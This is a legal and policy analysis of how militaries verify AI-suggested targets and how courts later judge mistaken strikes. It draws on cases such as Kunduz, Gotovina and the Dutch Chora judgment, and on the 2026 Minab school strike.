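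An officer can check the classification in two ways. She can look at some of the program's data and ask whether the result seems right, which Wolf calls a human plausibility test. This may catch glaring errors, but she is unlikely to retrace how the program combined dozens of features. She can also examine a feature that the program did not use, as in the reported check in Gaza that a proposed target was male. For the warehouse, she might find out whether pharmacies send vans there in the morning, which would be unlikely at an arms store.

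Identification and location connect the file to a place on the ground. A soldier who sees an enemy in uniform knows where the target is, but a program that classifies targets from stored data may not have their current positions, so someone has to find them again. The program may supply coordinates, match a face or track a mobile phone, but the coordinates may be for the building next door, or someone else may be carrying the phone. During the Kosovo war in 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for another building. For the warehouse, the officer can check the coordinates against a recent image and confirm the building with a source other than the one that supplied the coordinates.

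Wolf argues that the duty to verify a target includes identifying it, although the usual examples concern whether the target is legally a military objective and could suggest that the duty ends there. In a hypothetical case, lawyers and analysts carefully establish that a factory is a military objective. To protect the pilots, the commander then orders an attack from very high altitude, where they cannot distinguish the factory from similar civilian ones. If the duty did not cover identification, carelessness at this last step could undo the earlier work without breaking the law.

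### Dates, origins and contrary evidence

Suppose the file on the warehouse contains four items that seem to agree.

| Item | Age | Origin of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Database entry: "arms store" | 14 months | One informant |
| Satellite image of guards and lorries | 9 days | Direct observation, but of guards and lorries, not of arms |
| Intelligence summary: "known arms store" | 6 days | Copied from the database entry |
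| The program's flag, 88% confidence | Today | Calculated from the other three |

The file contains only two observations, a recent one that does not show arms and one more than a year old that mentions them. A screen that displayed only the flag and today's date would hide this. The officer therefore needs to trace each label to the person or sensor that produced it, and use the date of the original observation instead of the date of the latest document that repeats it.

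Then she looks for evidence against the label. If the warehouse belonged to a medical wholesaler, there might be an entry in a business register, a notification from an aid organisation, or vans at the loading bay in the morning. Looking only for guards and lorries would not help her tell the difference, because both kinds of warehouse have them. She should also consider whether the enemy planted the evidence. Sari cites an expert manual on air and missile warfare that calls for sufficiently up-to-date and reliable sources and warns of enemy disinformation.

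Finally, she records her reason. A useful entry would read, "The only report of arms is 14 months old. The image shows guards but no munitions. A drone is free at 05:00, and we know of no plan to move the stock before then. Decision postponed." An entry such as "Confirmed, 88%" would only repeat the program's output. If she later recommends an attack, her entry should also list the checks she left out and why they were not feasible.

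### Why independent sources matter

The Danish military manual calls for several types of information about a target, preferably independent of one another. Suppose that, given the program's flag, the odds are 4 to 1 that the warehouse is military, so one in five such warehouses is civilian. A further, independent source reports "military" for 90% of military buildings and 10% of civilian ones. If it reports "military" for this warehouse, the odds are multiplied by 90/10, or 9.

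| Evidence after the flag | Odds that the target is military | Chance that it is civilian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| One source reports "military" | 36 to 1 | 2.7% |
| A second source copies the first | 36 to 1 | 2.7% |
| A second, independent source reports "military" | 324 to 1 | 0.3% |

If the second source only copied the first, it adds no evidence, because it would have repeated the first source's report whether or not the report was true. The chance of error is then 2.7%, compared with 0.3% if the second source is independent. At 340 targets a day, 2.7% would mean about nine civilian targets a day, and 0.3% about one. If there is an even chance that the second source only copied the first, the chance of error is about 1.6%.

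For this calculation, two sources are independent if, when the building is civilian, a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely. Two sensors made by different companies can fail this test if the same decoy fools both. The program may also have already used a source. The informant's report, the image and the summary all helped produce the flag, so the 4 to 1 odds already include them. If the officer finds the informant's report in the file and multiplies the odds by 9, she counts the report twice. She has no additional source yet, and the drone would be the first.

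The drone footage may also contradict the flag. If it shows pharmacy vans collecting boxes, and this evidence is as strong as the other sources but points the other way, the odds that the warehouse is military fall from 4:1 to 4:9. The probability that it is civilian is then 69%.

The result also depends on the starting odds. If only about half of a program's flags are correct, as in the earlier scan of 10,000 objects, the odds start near 1 to 1. Even two independent sources then leave an error chance of about 1.2%. The officer needs to know how often the program's flags are correct in this theatre before she can judge how many more sources to seek.

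### From the approved file to the attack

Suppose drone footage shows soldiers unloading munitions crates at a warehouse, and the commander approves the target on Monday for an attack on Friday. The munitions may be moved on Wednesday. Sari's analysis helps explain why the duty to verify the target continues after approval. He asks which parts of verification an autonomous weapon could perform after activation, but he takes the content of the duty from the general law of targeting, so his account also applies to the warehouse.

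Sari divides target verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and individuation, which means confirming that the object about to be hit is the one the staff checked. NATO's procedure for planned attacks spreads this work over several steps. Staff build a file on the target, others review the quality of the intelligence, and the lawfulness of an attack is assessed later. These steps all concern the target as described in the file, and may take place weeks before the attack. Only positive identification, shortly before the strike, confirms that the actual object is the one in the file. Sari concludes that the staff have not fully discharged the duty to verify the target until then.

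The Danish and Norwegian military manuals state that a target's place on an approved list does not discharge the duty to verify it. The British manual requires constant review of such lists and gives the example of a headquarters that has moved. Following a procedure may not be enough either. Sari cites the researcher Merel Ekelhof's observation that staff can sometimes make a formal positive identification from a single source that does not show whether the object is a lawful target. In the warehouse example, a matching roof would confirm that it is the right building, but not that the arms are still inside.

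Article 57(2)(b) adds a duty to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. This duty is not limited to planners and commanders, so a drone operator who sees pharmacy vans at the loading bay on Friday morning must stop the attack if she can, or warn someone who can. The ICRC's 1973 commentary on the draft Protocol dealt separately with those who launch an attack because earlier observations may have been partly wrong and circumstances may have changed.

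The duty is of little use if the warning arrives too late. The headquarters should know how long a warning takes to reach the person who can stop the attack, and how late in the attack that person can still act. Software can help by continuing to compare new images with the approved file, but only if it alerts the staff to changes instead of just lowering a confidence figure.

Sari and the ICRC disagree about how much of target verification a machine may do. The ICRC accepts that machines can perform technical tasks but says people must decide whether an object is a military objective. Sari replies that gathering, matching and judging information mix factual and legal questions, and that nothing in Article 57 reserves each step for a person. In his view, people must take part when it is feasible and they would verify the target with more confidence than the machine, other things being equal.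 A person using decision support still formally makes the decision, but the dispute matters if she simply adopts the program's label "military objective". In the ICRC's view, she has then left out a judgement the law requires of her, while Sari's view would require the program's output to be at least as reliable as the duty demands, which nobody can claim without test results.

### Whether the duty extends to the AI system

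Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked" and does not mention the tools they use. Israel and others argue for looking at the wider targeting process, in which staff verify targets as they would without AI. On that argument, software errors matter little because staff will catch them.

Wolf considers measuring the program's error rate the first possible precaution in choosing its features. Without that figure, a commander cannot tell how much a further check would help. If the program is wrong about two in ten of its proposed targets, halving its errors would spare ten civilian targets per hundred proposals. If it is wrong about one in a hundred, halving its errors would spare one per two hundred. A burdensome improvement might be feasible in the first case but not in the second. Wolf thinks using the program may amount to an indiscriminate attack if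 the error rate is extremely high and the staff don't correct it.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) goes further, arguing that target verification and the other precautions depend on the attacker being able to foresee how a system will perform. An attacker who fielded a poorly understood system would therefore be unable to comply, whether or not a particular strike harmed civilians. This seems too broad for decision support because an attacker can sometimes verify a target without relying on the program, as with the shed that reconnaissance troops had watched.

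Whether the staff must check the program itself should depend on how far they rely on it. If they count its flag as evidence, they have to assess its reliability, just as they would assess an informant's. The American law-of-war manual lists a review of the accuracy and reliability of the supporting information first among its examples of feasible precautions. An officer verifying a port warehouse as a target shortly before an attack cannot retest the software, but those who planned its use could have given her its error rate for such buildings, the version they tested and the date of the last audit. If they had time to measure the error rate and nobody did, they omitted a feasible check.

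The same reasoning can favour AI. Wolf notes that choosing a slower human method may be a precaution if it produces fewer errors, but sees no inherent reason for AI to produce more. If tests showed that the program mistook fewer civilian warehouses for arms stores than analysts did, refusing to use it could be hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets.

### Speed as an excuse for missing checks

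Suppose the commander has told the staff to process so many targets that the officer has about a minute to assess the warehouse and cannot wait for the drone to check it. It is disputed whether the commander may call the drone check infeasible.

Militaries argue for speed because delay can be dangerous. A mobile launcher may fire and leave within minutes, and its rockets may kill civilians as well as soldiers. An enemy that uses AI will also act faster. In its April 2026 targeting doctrine, described in Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon expects AI to shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle" and "increase the tempo of operations". When it released its revised manual in 2023, the Pentagon affirmed that the law does not prevent commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments of the available information. Sari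 agrees that human checks can slow an attack so much that it loses almost all its military advantage, and that the duty to verify does not always require them.

Human Rights Watch replies that feasibility is not "infinitely elastic" and that a party should not be able to create time pressure and then use it to excuse the precautions it left out. A commander who chooses an AI-enabled method that leaves too little time for target verification has created that shortage. As one example of the push for speed, Human Rights Watch cites ASGARD, a British prototype tested in Estonia in 2025 that officials said cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes.

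Article 57 does not specify whether a self-imposed pace counts among the circumstances at the time, and Human Rights Watch supports its conclusion with an academic article rather than a court judgment. But its argument is convincing in the warehouse example. An enemy about to fire a launcher limits the time for checks, but if nothing suggests that the arms in the warehouse are about to be moved, only the commander's schedule prevents the officer from waiting for the drone.

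A commander could answer that the schedule has military value, for example because hitting hundreds of targets on the first night would stop the enemy from dispersing its weapons. Under Wolf's test, losing that advantage can count against checking. But the commander then has to weigh the loss against the civilians a check might save, for each target or at least each kind of target. The risk of dispersal may justify striking launchers and aircraft quickly while still leaving time to check warehouses.

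Staffing is also partly the commander's choice. Checking 340 targets a day for half an hour each takes 170 hours, or about 21 officers working eight-hour shifts. A small force under attack may not have that many officers, but a large force that planned its campaign for months would struggle to argue that adding 21 reviewers was infeasible, especially if it had used AI to reduce its targeting staff.

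The new American doctrine says that relying on AI exclusively "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but Bloomberg News reports that it does not supply them. Even without them, a headquarters can record who set each deadline and what it expected to lose by waiting. For the warehouse, "no time" would not be a sufficient entry, but "Informant reports that lorries will remove the arms at 03:00" might be if somebody had checked the informant.

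## Judging afterwards whether the decision was lawful

Suppose the commander approved the attack on the warehouse, and investigators later find burnt medicine in the ruins and no trace of weapons. They know the target was civilian, but they must still determine whether the decision to attack it was unlawful, whether anyone committed a crime, and whether the state owes compensation. Courts have dealt with such questions in cases involving informants, artillery and air strikes. None of the decided cases described below concerned AI, so they can be applied to decision support only by analogy.

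### The reasonable commander standard

Under the reasonable commander standard, an inquiry asks what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. The phrase does not appear in Additional Protocol I. An influential version comes from the Yugoslavia tribunal's 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. As the ICRC's *A. Trial Chamber, Judgement and Opinion* reproduces it, the test for proportionality is whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, who made reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Similarly, the judges held that an attacker may target a person of doubtful status only if it is reasonable to believe that the person is a combatant.

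The outcome of an attack doesn't determine whether the decision was lawful, because the commander has to follow the rules before she knows the outcome. If she broke the law whenever a building turned out to be civilian, no amount of checking could ensure that she complied. An attack based on a guess is still unlawful if the building turns out to be a military target.

An early example is the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated the Norwegian region of Finnmark in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him, which they never did. The Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* recounts that the judges considered the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time" and decided that his conclusion might have been faulty but was not criminal. On its own, this test could excuse any sincere belief, however careless.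 According to the Asser Institute, a book on the case argues that the belief must also be objectively reasonable, and uses newly discovered documents to question whether Rendulic really thought the devastation necessary.

Investigators can still use what they find in the ruins as evidence. If the warehouse held medicine, they can check whether the headquarters already had signs of this, such as Tuesday's drone footage of pharmacy vans. A system like Maven, which reportedly processes some 6 million pages a day, will often contain such signs. Nobody can expect a commander to know every page, but making reasonable use of the information probably includes a ten-second search for the warehouse's address. No court has yet decided how much searching the standard requires of someone with such a system.

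A casualty figure doesn't settle whether a strike is proportionate either. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) criticises the growing reliance on figures such as the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a limit on expected civilian casualties that commanders use in approving strikes. Suppose the limit is five deaths and the software predicts four. The commander may have authority to approve the strike, but she still has to judge whether four deaths would be excessive for destroying a half-empty arms store.

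### From test results to reasonable reliance

Testing bears on the lawfulness of a decision through a short argument:

1. A commander who counts a source as evidence for an attack needs reasonable grounds for relying on it.
2. Whether she has them depends on what she knows, or could readily find out, about the source's reliability.
3. For an AI system, this knowledge comes mainly from tests in conditions comparable to those of the attack.
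4. Relying on a system that nobody has tested in such conditions is therefore harder to defend.

West (2024) draws a stricter conclusion in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, arguing that the law prohibits a commander from relying on a decision-support system if she lacks confidence that doing so upholds the rules of war. West lists what the commander should know beforehand, including how many people or objects of doubtful status are on the battlefield, how well the system distinguishes military people and objects from civilian ones, how often its data are updated, and how it weighs old information against new. Courts have not adopted this list. A flat prohibition also seems too broad, because a commander might use a system only to decide where to look.

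#### When a good check makes up for a weak tool

If drone footage shows soldiers carrying munitions into the warehouse, the commander can rely on the footage. She used the software's flag to decide where to send the drone, and the software's error rate hardly matters once she has the footage. The argument above therefore applies only to sources she counts as evidence.

But the check has to be good enough to replace the flag. Dorsey writes that people often treat errors in decision-support systems as unimportant because they assume human oversight will correct them. Suppose 20 of every 100 flags are wrong. If the staff catch 90% of the wrong ones and reject no correct ones, two errors remain among 82 accepted targets, or 2.4%. If they catch only 40%, as in the earlier example of hurried operators, 12 errors remain among 92, or 13%. A commander who cites human review to defend relying on a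 weak tool needs some evidence that the review works.

#### Unmeasured human sources and the Kunduz strike

Commanders have long acted on informants whose error rates nobody has measured. On 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers near Kunduz in northern Afghanistan, and the tankers got stuck on a sandbank later that day. That night, a German officer, Colonel K., had aircraft video of the tankers and many people around them. An informant said by telephone that they were all insurgents. K. turned down the pilots' suggestion of a low pass to scatter the crowd and ordered them to drop two 500-pound bombs. But villagers had come to collect fuel, and the dead included two sons of Abdul Hanan, aged 12 and 8.

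German federal prosecutors closed their criminal investigation of K. in 2010. Rešlová's *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany* reproduces their reasons from a later judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. The prosecutors reasoned that the informant had given K. reliable information a few days earlier, that his description matched the video, and that K. had him called at least seven times to confirm that no civilians were present. They also noted that it was the middle of the night and that the nearest village was at least 850 metres away.

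This is a very weak test of reliability. If the informant's record consisted of one correct report, his error rate could have been as high as 95%, by the formula used earlier for trials without an error. The seven calls all went to the same man, so they did not provide independent confirmation. The video showed tankers and people, but it could not confirm that the people were insurgents, because the Taliban dressed like civilians. On that decisive point, K. relied mainly on the one informant, who was wrong.

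The prosecutors accepted it anyway, so the law does not generally require measured reliability. But they did ask about the source's record, and an army can learn far more about software than K. could learn about his informant that night. It can test a program on hundreds of buildings before the war starts, and it has more reason to do so, because a fault in the program may recur at every similar building. If nobody bothered to run the tests, comparing the program to an informant is a weak defence. Records of the program's use in the same town could replace formal trials if they include investigations of what the flagged buildings really were.

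#### The 200-metre standard

In the case of Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general, the trial judges used an accuracy figure without evidence for it. Croatian artillery had shelled four towns in 1995, and the Yugoslavia tribunal had to decide whether the gunners had aimed at military targets. According to the appeal judgment in the ICRC's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*, the trial judges assumed that any shell landing within 200 metres of a legitimate target had been fired at it, and treated shells that landed further away as evidence of an unlawful attack.

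All five appeal judges rejected the way the trial judges had arrived at the 200-metre margin. According to the transcript published by the tribunal, the ICTY, the trial judgment did not indicate that any evidence suggested this margin. Experts had testified that wind and air temperature affect accuracy, but the trial judges had acknowledged that they had too little evidence to make findings on these factors for each town. A majority of the appeal judges then acquitted Gotovina and his co-defendant, Mladen Markač, in 2012. According to IWPR, a news organisation that covered the trials, the majority concluded that no reasonable court could have found the attacks unlawful beyond reasonable doubt.

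The choice of margin mattered a great deal. tportal's *Gotovina defence* reports the general's lawyers' claim that only 13 of at least 1,205 shells, about 1%, landed more than 400 metres from a target. Judges Pocar and Agius dissented from the acquittal on appeal. Pocar asked whether the majority thought the right margin was 400 metres, 100 or none, according to the SENSE Center, which documented the tribunal's work. Agius warned that without any standard it would be practically impossible to call an attack indiscriminate.

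A court judging AI-supported strikes would face a similar problem. If the prosecution claims that a program was too unreliable to use in a particular town, it needs evidence of the error rate there. A defence lawyer who cites 94% accuracy at desert depots has not shown the error rate in that town either. Agius's warning also applies, because an army that never tests its software leaves prosecutors with no figure to cite. Doubt favours the accused in a criminal trial, so the missing tests could help the defence.

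#### Secret test results

An army may have good reasons to keep test results secret, since an enemy who knew that solar panels confused the launcher software would install them for that purpose. The argument about reliance still holds when the results are kept from the public, because it depends on what the commander knows. A two-page summary of error rates and known weaknesses would be enough for her. If the results are too secret to share with her, she cannot cite them as her reason for trusting the system.

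Secrecy becomes a problem when a judge later wants to see the test results. Some courts can examine secret evidence in closed session or ask for a summary. If the state refuses both, the effect depends on which side has the burden of proof. The refusal may prevent a criminal conviction, but it may also cause the state to lose a civil case in which it has to explain the attack.

### Approval and known faults

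The commander will probably point out that the army had approved the system. This helps her defence, because she can't rerun the trials and may normally assume that equipment issued to her works under the approved conditions. It helps much more if the approval lists those conditions and the measured error rates than if it reads only "cleared for operational use".

She still has to judge the attack herself, even if the system is approved. If the approval covers towns on one stretch of coast and the warehouse is in another region, she is using the system outside its approved conditions. Even within those conditions, she has to notice and consider evidence that contradicts the flag, such as pharmacy vans at the loading bay of a warehouse flagged as an arms store.

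Her defence is considerably weaker if she knew about a fault and ignored it. For example, if she had read in a bulletin that the program confuses medical depots with arms stores, but approved the attack without asking for another source, she cannot say that she had no reason to doubt the flag.

An army gains only limited legal protection by not looking for faults, because the reasonable commander standard also covers information that was reasonably available, including the results of tests the army could easily have run. An inquiry has to find out who received any warning of a fault. If the warning reached the test office and a general but not the officer viewing the warehouse on her screen, it may have been reasonable for her to rely on the system but unreasonable for the general not to pass the warning on.

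### Individual crimes and the dispute over recklessness

To convict the officer or the commander of attacking civilians, a court has to establish what that person intended and knew. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects. Its general rule on intent and knowledge requires that the accused meant to cause the result or was aware that it would occur in the ordinary course of events. The separate crime of launching a disproportionate attack requires that the accused knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive.

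Recklessness lies between intention and carelessness. A reckless person realises that the warehouse may well be civilian, accepts that possibility and attacks anyway. The Galić judges held that wilfully attacking civilians includes recklessness but excludes negligence. The ICC's judges have generally read their statute as requiring more than recklessness. Lawyers disagree about whether the wider Galić rule is customary law and whether national courts should follow it. The question also matters for the school strike in Minab, where a UN mission made a finding on recklessness.

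The Galić judgment is itself unclear about whether the attacker must have known that the victims were civilians. In the text that the ICRC reproduces, the prosecution must show that he "was aware or should have been aware" of their civilian status. The tribunal's own summary on the ICTY website omits "should have been aware", which sounds like negligence, a standard the judgment excludes. Both versions add that, where the victims' status was in doubt, the prosecution must show that a reasonable person could not have believed they were combatants.

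Suppose tests showed that one in five of the program's "arms store" labels was wrong in this town. The commander had read the results, had time for a drone check, and approved the attack without one. Under the Galić rule, a prosecutor could argue that she was reckless because she accepted a known 20% risk of attacking a civilian building. She would reply that it was reasonable to trust a label that was right four times out of five. Under the ICC's rule, a conviction is unlikely, because she expected to hit an arms store. If nobody had tested the program, the argument that she was reckless would be weaker, unless she had other reasons to distrust the program.

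If she approves ten such targets during a campaign without further checks, and the errors are independent, the chance of attacking at least one civilian building is about 89%. Over 100 targets, it is practically certain. Courts have not settled the difficult question of whether, in AI-supported targeting, knowing that some targets are civilian amounts to knowing that any particular one is. A prosecutor would probably have a stronger case against the person who set the policy than against an officer who handled one of the 100 targets.

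An honest mistake of fact will usually prevent a conviction for an intentional attack, because someone who believes that she is bombing munitions does not intend to bomb medicine. Under the ICC's statute, a mistake excludes responsibility if it negates the required mental element. Read literally, this means an honest but foolish belief could be enough. According to the book on Rendulic, the mistake must also be reasonable. If so, test results matter to this defence because they help show whether it was reasonable to rely on the program. Otherwise, a commander who sincerely relied on an untested program has the same defence as one who relied on a tested program.

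The prosecutors in the Kunduz case did not have to resolve this, because they found K.'s belief sincere and justified. They required direct intent to cause disproportionate civilian harm, and K. had expected none. Germany's parliamentary inquiry concluded that he had partly violated NATO's rules of engagement and should not have ordered the strike, although it found his decision understandable. The prosecutors considered breaches of those rules irrelevant to whether the strike was lawful, because the rules gave civilians more protection than the law required.

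### Command responsibility

A superior can also be guilty because of her subordinates' crimes. Under the customary rule that West quotes, this requires that she knew or had reason to know of the crimes and did not take the necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent them or punish those responsible. The ICC's statute uses "should have known" for military commanders, which may be a stricter standard.

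Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and software is not a subordinate. If the program mislabelled the warehouse and every officer honestly believed the label, no subordinate committed the crime of intentionally attacking civilians. The general above them is then not guilty under this doctrine, even if she fielded a bad program. West argues that a commander who did not reasonably understand how the system worked is directly or indirectly liable for a resulting war crime. But a bad decision to use a system does not establish that a subordinate committed a crime, or that the commander had the intent a direct charge requires.

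The doctrine could still matter in AI-supported targeting. Suppose audit logs show that a team keeps changing the label "civilian" to "military" without new evidence, because it has to deliver 50 targets a day. A general who receives that audit has reason to suspect that her officers are knowingly putting civilian buildings on the strike list. She must investigate and stop them. If the audit instead shows that they approve wrong labels because they are tired, it is evidence of negligence. She should still act immediately, but the audit may not give her notice of a crime.

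Commanders are also professionally responsible for how their units train and work, and an army can dismiss or discipline a general for fielding an untested system even if no court could convict her.

West distinguishes hardware malfunctions from software errors, such as a program that fails to adapt to the battlefield. Neither leads to criminal liability if it was unforeseeable and no human was at fault. Testing affects what counts as unforeseeable. Once a trial has shown that the software fails over snow, nobody who has read the report can claim that the same failure was unforeseeable.

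### State responsibility and the Chora judgment

A state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces, so an attack is attributed to it even if a program recommended the target. It is harder to say whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaches the rules of war at all.

On one view, an attack based on a reasonable mistake about the target is not a breach, because the rules on distinction and precautions require attackers to act reasonably on the available information. On a stricter view, an attack on a civilian object is a breach whatever the attacker believed. Supporters of the stricter view can point out that mistake is not among the recognised excuses for a state's wrongful acts, which West lists as self-defence, consent, distress, necessity, countermeasures and force majeure. West argues that states that want the benefits of autonomous weapons must accept responsibility when the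 weapons behave unpredictably and carry out indiscriminate or disproportionate attacks.

In 2022, the Hague District Court applied the reasonable commander test to a state. On 17 June 2007, Dutch forces had bombed a quala, a walled residential complex, during a battle with the Taliban in the Chora valley in Afghanistan. Just Security's *Dutch Court, Applying IHL, Delivers Civil Judgment for Victims of 2007 Afghanistan* reports that 18 people from four families died. Survivors and relatives sued the Netherlands.

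*The Netherlands, Fighting in the Chora District (Afghanistan)* (Bamnios) reproduces a translation of the judgment. The state could point to a map that showed enemy units near the quala about 20 hours before the bombing, and to fire from roughly that direction about 15 hours before it. The judges found that this did not show that anyone had fired from the quala itself, because the Taliban had been moving past it. They also found that the reports were too old and that there was no evidence anyone had verified the suspicion. An air controller's "positive identification" established only that the pilot was looking at the building the staff had chosen.

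The state's lawyers argued that there must have been more recent intelligence, perhaps about Taliban leaders inside. The court rejected this as too vague. The state had not claimed that the intelligence definitely existed, or that it had to withhold details to protect informants. The judges therefore assumed, for the purposes of the case, that a reasonable commander would not have had enough information, and ordered the state to pay compensation.

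The state lost the civil case because it could not explain its choice of target. The judges did not find that the quala was civilian, or that anyone had committed a war crime. Earlier reviews by the Dutch state, the UN mission in Afghanistan and the Afghan human rights commission had found that Dutch forces complied with the law, and prosecutors had declined to investigate further. On 3 February 2023 the government decided not to appeal. In a letter quoted by The Independent, the defence minister wrote that the ministry had no further information to show that the quala was a military target.

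This is one district court's ruling under Dutch civil procedure, and it does not bind courts elsewhere. The judges might also have demanded less explanation for a strike under fire, since they stressed that the Dutch had deliberately bombed the building hours after the fighting had died down. But if a state defended the attack on the warehouse with only the entry "arms store, 88%", a court following the same reasoning would want to know what the figure was based on and how old the underlying reports were.

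Decision support complicates this judgment because knowledge within a state is spread over many offices. Suppose the test office knew that the program mislabelled medical depots and never told the headquarters. The Chora judges looked at what the responsible commander could know, and by that test the state might not be liable. But the test office is also part of the state, and by withholding the warning it prevented the staff from taking a feasible precaution. It would be odd if a state could avoid responsibility by keeping its own commanders uninformed.

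### The record an inquiry needs

The Kunduz investigators could reconstruct much of K.'s decision because the aircraft's infrared video and radio recordings had been secured immediately. Hanan complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the German investigation had been ineffective. The court unanimously rejected the complaint in 2021, according to its press release, reprinted in Blätter's *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend* (2021). It found that the investigation had reliably established how K. chose and verified the target, but it did not decide whether the strike was lawful. It criticised K.'s involvement in some of the first interviews and visits, because the investigation concerned his own responsibility.

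In the Chora case, nobody had logged two of the day's contacts with the enemy. Airwars' *The Bombing of Quala 4131* (2024) reports that the Dutch defence ministry said important evidence must have been lost or destroyed, while the victims' lawyers argued that it had probably never existed. Fifteen years later, the court could not tell which was true.

For an AI-supported decision, an inquiry needs at least the following.

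| Record | Use in the inquiry |
|---|---|
| Version of the software and model, with settings | Finding the test results that applied and rerunning the case |
| Every input, with its date and origin | Detecting old reports and copies of the same report |
| The complete output | Checking what the system recommended, since a language model may answer differently when rerun |
| Stated confidence | Comparing it with how often such outputs were right in tests |
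| What the operator saw on the screen | Separating information shown to her from information buried in a database |
| Time spent and files opened | Judging whether she could have noticed the error |
| Her reasons, including checks she left out | Assessing whether her reliance was reasonable |
| Warnings and approval limits in force | Establishing who knew about a fault and when |

Software can record most of this automatically, but it can't record the officer's reasons unless she writes them down. Asking a language model afterwards why it recommended the warehouse is a poor substitute for keeping the original inputs and output, because the model will produce a plausible explanation that may have little to do with what determined its answer.

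An inquiry can rerun a model only if someone has kept the version that was used, so recording the version number is not enough. After the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, for example, an inquiry into a strike from the spring might be unable to rerun the language model Maven used at the time, unless someone had preserved access to it. Contracts should require vendors to keep old versions available for inquiries. The logs should be stored outside the unit that carried out the strike, so that its members cannot alter them.

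The law of war has no detailed rule on which evidence to keep. Just Security's *Investigating (Mis)conduct in War is Already Difficult* notes that the law obliges states to suppress violations but doesn't specify how to investigate them. According to the article, records from AI systems could make inquiries easier, but the systems' opacity could make those records harder to interpret. The judges in the Chora case expected the state to keep its information for as long as victims could bring a claim, which is five years in the Netherlands according to Just Security. Criminal inquiries may begin much later.

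Some Dutch soldiers objected that the court had ignored the pressure of combat, and the legal scholar Marten Zwanenburg considers the duty to record a heavy burden on the state. This objection is fair for a platoon under fire in 2007, but much weaker for a headquarters whose software already stores every image and click. Writing two sentences of reasons takes perhaps 30 seconds, so doing it for 340 targets a day would take less than three hours of staff time.

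### The 2024 strike in Iraq

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone struck an American base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed a civilian, and in a letter of January 2025 it offered his family condolences but did not explain what had happened.

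That same February, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that the military had used computer vision "to identify where there might be threats", referring to Project Maven. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when its reporters and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson replied that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson added that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

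The two answers are compatible only if "no indication" means the investigators found no record. The lack of a record is weak evidence if nobody kept such records or looked for them. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not examine the technology used to choose targets. The investigators here may have established that the strike killed al-Rawi but not asked how the car became a target.

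It therefore remains unknown whether AI played any part in his death. Even if Maven had picked out the car, its identification might have been correct. The mistake might then have been failing to notice a man standing beside the car, or there might have been no unlawful mistake. An inquiry could begin to distinguish these possibilities if it had the software's output, the images the operator saw and the reason for approving the strike.

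In 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then headed the agency that oversaw Maven, said the agency had created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. Investigators could use such a label to answer the question the spokesperson could not, if staff copy it into the target file and keep it there after the strike. If an analyst retypes the coordinates into a new document without the label, the next inquiry will again find no indication that AI was used.

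## The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. Reporters have learned far more about the decisions behind this strike than about those behind the strike that killed al-Rawi in Iraq. But most of their information comes from anonymous officials, and the Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

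### The attack and the death toll

Two missiles struck the school building and its grounds and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) reports a count by the news outlet Drop Site, whose reporters interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers, of at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. The Balochistan Human Rights Group counts at least 168 dead, about 110 of them children, and 95 injured. *The 11:30 Crime*, by Iran's Foreign Ministry, counts 168 dead students. This equals the Baloch group's total for all the dead, so the ministry may have counted the adults as students. The highest figure, 175 dead, comes from the headline of Newswav's *Old intelligence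 and AI*.

President Trump suggested in March that Iran might have been responsible, since "other nations have Tomahawks", according to The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026). But weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of an American Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report of 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The US government has never publicly accepted this finding, although Trump told reporters in June that "mistakes are made", according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*.

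The missiles that hit the school were probably aimed at it. The school stands on the inner edge of a Revolutionary Guard compound (Human Rights Watch, 2026), and Amnesty International (2026) found that the attack struck it individually, along with 12 structures in the compound. This suggests that planners had listed the school building as a separate target.

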